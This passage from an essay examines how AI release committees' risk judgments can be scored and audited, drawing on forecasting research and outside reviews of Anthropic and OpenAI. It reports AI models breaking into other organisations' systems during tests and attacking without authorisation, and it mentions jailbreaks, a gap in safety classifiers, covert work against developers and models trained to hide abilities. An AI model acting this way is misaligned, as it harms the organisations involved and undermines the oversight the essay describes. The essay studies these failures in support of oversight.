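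Releases aren't independent, either. Suppose the 60 releases came from six base models, and all the versions of a base model were either safe or unsafe together. The company would have only six independent clean results, which are compatible with a failure rate of 39%. Newer models also have abilities that the older ones lacked, so past safe releases may be weak evidence that the newer models are safe.

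A single failure can be much more informative if someone had practically ruled it out. In an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report on Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. The 24 safe flights before Challenger gave little evidence about which estimate was better, since such a run had a 79% chance even under the engineers' figure. The loss of the 25th flight was 1,000 times as likely under the engineers' figure as under the managers'. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1.5%.

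A record can also look clean because nobody has found the failures. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed some transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff came across a fourth incident, from January, while assembling transcripts for outside reviewers in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anyone who scored a January forecast of such incidents in July would have compared it with a record that lacked the fourth incident.

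A broken safeguard can also go unnoticed through luck. According to the blog post on Anthropic's August report, the company revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests. If nobody exploited the gap, a count of disasters would be the same as if the filters had worked all along.

### The models nobody released

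Even a long and accurate record of launches would leave out the models the committee held back. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes they can observe. A judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have fled, and a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid a loan.

A release committee's record shows outcomes only for the models it released. For example, a committee might release 80 models at a stated risk of 2.5% each and hold 20 at a stated risk of 30% each. If two of the 80 cause harm, the forecast for the released models was accurate. But the record would be the same whether six of the 20 held models were unsafe, as forecast, or all 20 were safe and held back unnecessarily.

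Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found a partial solution for New York City bail cases in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). Cases are assigned to judges more or less at random, and some judges release many more defendants than others. The defendants released by lenient judges therefore show what some of those jailed by strict judges would have done if released. With this method, the researchers estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people.

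AI companies have no equivalent of a lenient judge to compare with, since each model normally goes to only one committee. The closest comparison is a rival's launch of a similar model, but the rival may have different safeguards and customers. Some lenders deliberately approve a few applicants they would normally refuse, accepting the losses in order to learn from the results. An AI company can't responsibly do that with a model that might help someone build a weapon. But it can keep testing the model after holding it back, to find out whether the particular fault the committee feared is real.

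### Predictions that come due within months

Committee members could make many predictions that somebody can score fairly soon. Before each launch, every member could privately write down probabilities for questions like these:

- Will the final tests put the model above a danger threshold?
- Will outside testers find a widely effective jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's refusals, within 30 days?
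- Will the company record an incident in which the model enters a system without permission?
- Will the company withdraw the model or tighten its restrictions within 90 days?

With twenty questions per launch and five launches a year, each member would make 100 scored forecasts a year. If a member said 10% every time and 25 of the events happened, the record would be strong evidence of poor calibration. A calibrated forecaster would do that badly by chance less than once in 10,000 tries if the questions were independent. Questions about the same launch are related, so the evidence would be weaker, but still much stronger than a record of ten launches with one failure.

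Before the launch of GPT-6 Astra, for example, reviewers could have forecast whether outside testers would find that it attacked without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models. The UK's AI Security Institute later found that it did. A reviewer who had given such a finding a 5% chance would have a Brier score of 0.90, worse than the 0.36 of a reviewer who had said 40%.

Scoring members' forecasts can create bad incentives. A member who predicted that a model would stay on the market would lower her score by recommending its withdrawal, so the people who decide on withdrawals shouldn't forecast them. Skill at predicting jailbreaks may not carry over to predicting catastrophes, because forecasters have far fewer past catastrophes to learn from.

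The members' private estimates are useful even before the outcome of a release is known. Suppose five people read the same report and put the risk of serious harm at 0.2%, 0.5%, 0.8%, 3% and 8%. The average is 2.5% and the middle estimate is 0.8%, so with a 1% threshold the company would hold the model back if it used the average and release it if it used the middle estimate. A single agreed figure would hide this disagreement. A wide spread should prompt the members to ask what the others have seen, but a narrow one is only mildly reassuring, because they may all be making the same mistake.

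### Giving the same case to separate panels

A noise audit measures how much a decision depends on who happens to make it. An organisation gives the same case to several people or panels, who work separately, and compares their answers. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe one at an insurance company in their 2021 book *Noise*. Two underwriters' prices for the same customer typically differed by 55%, about five times as much as executives had expected.

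In a noise audit, an AI company has separate panels independently judge the same old release files. If pairs of panels disagreed on six of 20 files, and all the files were equally hard, each panel would be reaching the less common verdict about 18% of the time. The audit doesn't require a disaster to have happened, and it can include models that the company never released.

The company could catch mistakes that the panels share by planting cases with known answers. Some airport X-ray machines add fake images of weapons to pictures of real bags to check whether screeners notice. Similarly, a release panel could receive a file on a model that engineers had trained to hide a dangerous ability, mixed in with files on ordinary models. This would directly test whether the panel can tell dangerous models from ordinary ones, but only for faults that somebody at the company had already imagined.

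### Does keeping score improve judgment?

Training and scoring have improved forecasts in other fields. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training improved people's Brier scores by 6–11% in a four-year, US government-funded tournament on forecasting world events.

Structured elicitation, collecting experts' estimates by a fixed procedure, can also help. In one version, each expert first answers questions from the same field whose answers the organisers know, and the organisers give more weight to the experts who did well. Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke (2017) checked 33 such studies by holding back some of the known answers. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 26 of the studies.

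David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports, which are closer to a release committee's work. The analysts were very well calibrated. Their main fault was underconfidence, which was worse on questions that mattered more for policy. A release committee with the same habit would overstate small risks, and a company that compared the committee's forecasts with outcomes could notice and correct this.

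None of these results shows that people can learn to tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median "superforecaster", a forecaster with an outstanding record on short-term questions, put it at 0.38%. Months of debate hardly narrowed the gap. A committee with a 1% threshold would make opposite decisions depending on which group it believed.

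Forecasters with a good general record aren't necessarily more accurate about AI. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters in that tournament had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and the specialists had given it 8.6%.

### Anthropic's reviews of its own decisions

Anthropic has promised something close to a review of decisions. Its Risk Reports, which come out every three to six months, must cover decisions made between reports to start using a model inside the company. Anthropic commits to discussing how it made those decisions and whether they still look reasonable given what it has learned since.

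This tests the decision, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who have the final say on deployment, also approve the report assessing it. Hindsight is another problem. In a 1975 study of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth found that people misremembered their own predictions as closer to what had happened. So reviewers would need probabilities that staff wrote down beforehand.

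About once a year, an outside party also checks whether Anthropic has followed its policy, focusing on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A 2024 self-review, still on the company's policy page (Anthropic, 2026), suggests what such a check can find. The company finished one round of tests three days late, and some of its tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. The delay hardly matters, but weak testing could lead a committee to underestimate what every model it reviews can do.

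Anthropic requires a full outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request other reviews and must approve the reviewers. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. The reviewers normally get the report after the two executives have approved it, at about the same time as the board.

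Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* also contains a review by Claude of the misalignment assessment. A company's own model is an odd choice of reviewer here, since a misaligned model might be biased toward approving the assessment.

### METR agrees with the answer and doubts the method

METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from advanced AI, reviewed the same assessment in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

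A company's risk assessments can usually be right and still add very little information. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and that the company's method gives the answer "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. Getting the answer "low" then reduces the chance of a high risk only from 10% to 7.6%.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions. The reviewers tested the evidence and reasoning, but did not assess whether Anthropic should have released its models.

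METR had much more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This comes closer to testing a decision, because somebody at the company has to decide, yes or no, whether a model has crossed a threshold.

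Readers can't check most of the grounds for METR's view. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that evaluators should publish as much evidence as they can, partly so outsiders can tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one.

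Outside reviews can improve a company's written case. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version. By then Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model the conclusion covered, had been on the market for about three months.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If METR repeated this regularly, it could show whether one company consistently rates its risks lower than an outsider does.

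### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November 2026 that staff from four outside organisations would work inside the company. The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and on the terms that Mowshowitz (2026) collected in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | A limit on its work |
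|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | First phase covers only that run |
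| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |

Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December. Its staff can read the raw reasoning of a few models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released. They can ask for more access, which OpenAI can refuse, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

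OpenAI can ask both groups to remove confidential information from their reports. It can't ask Apollo to remove something just because it is unfavourable, and both groups can say publicly if redactions affected their conclusions. Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for a security hole that criminals could use, but a long one could keep a finding from the public until after a launch.

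Transluce isn't taking payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and can screen them for conflicts of interest, security and confidentiality. Its protocols for all four organisations also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Goodfire's position is more awkward because, according to a report in The Information cited by Mowshowitz, OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down.

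In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-level" access. Many safety researchers think the company's new safety programme falls far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or provide more evidence for them. None of the four organisations has the job of judging whether OpenAI was right to release a particular model.

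Transluce's findings could help test the judgment of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. Transluce will give its complete report to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a release. Before opening the report, the committee could ask each member of the advisory group to write down how likely Transluce is to have found a serious gap in OpenAI's tests. One answer would prove little, but after a few dozen questions like this, the board would have some idea of whose estimates to trust.
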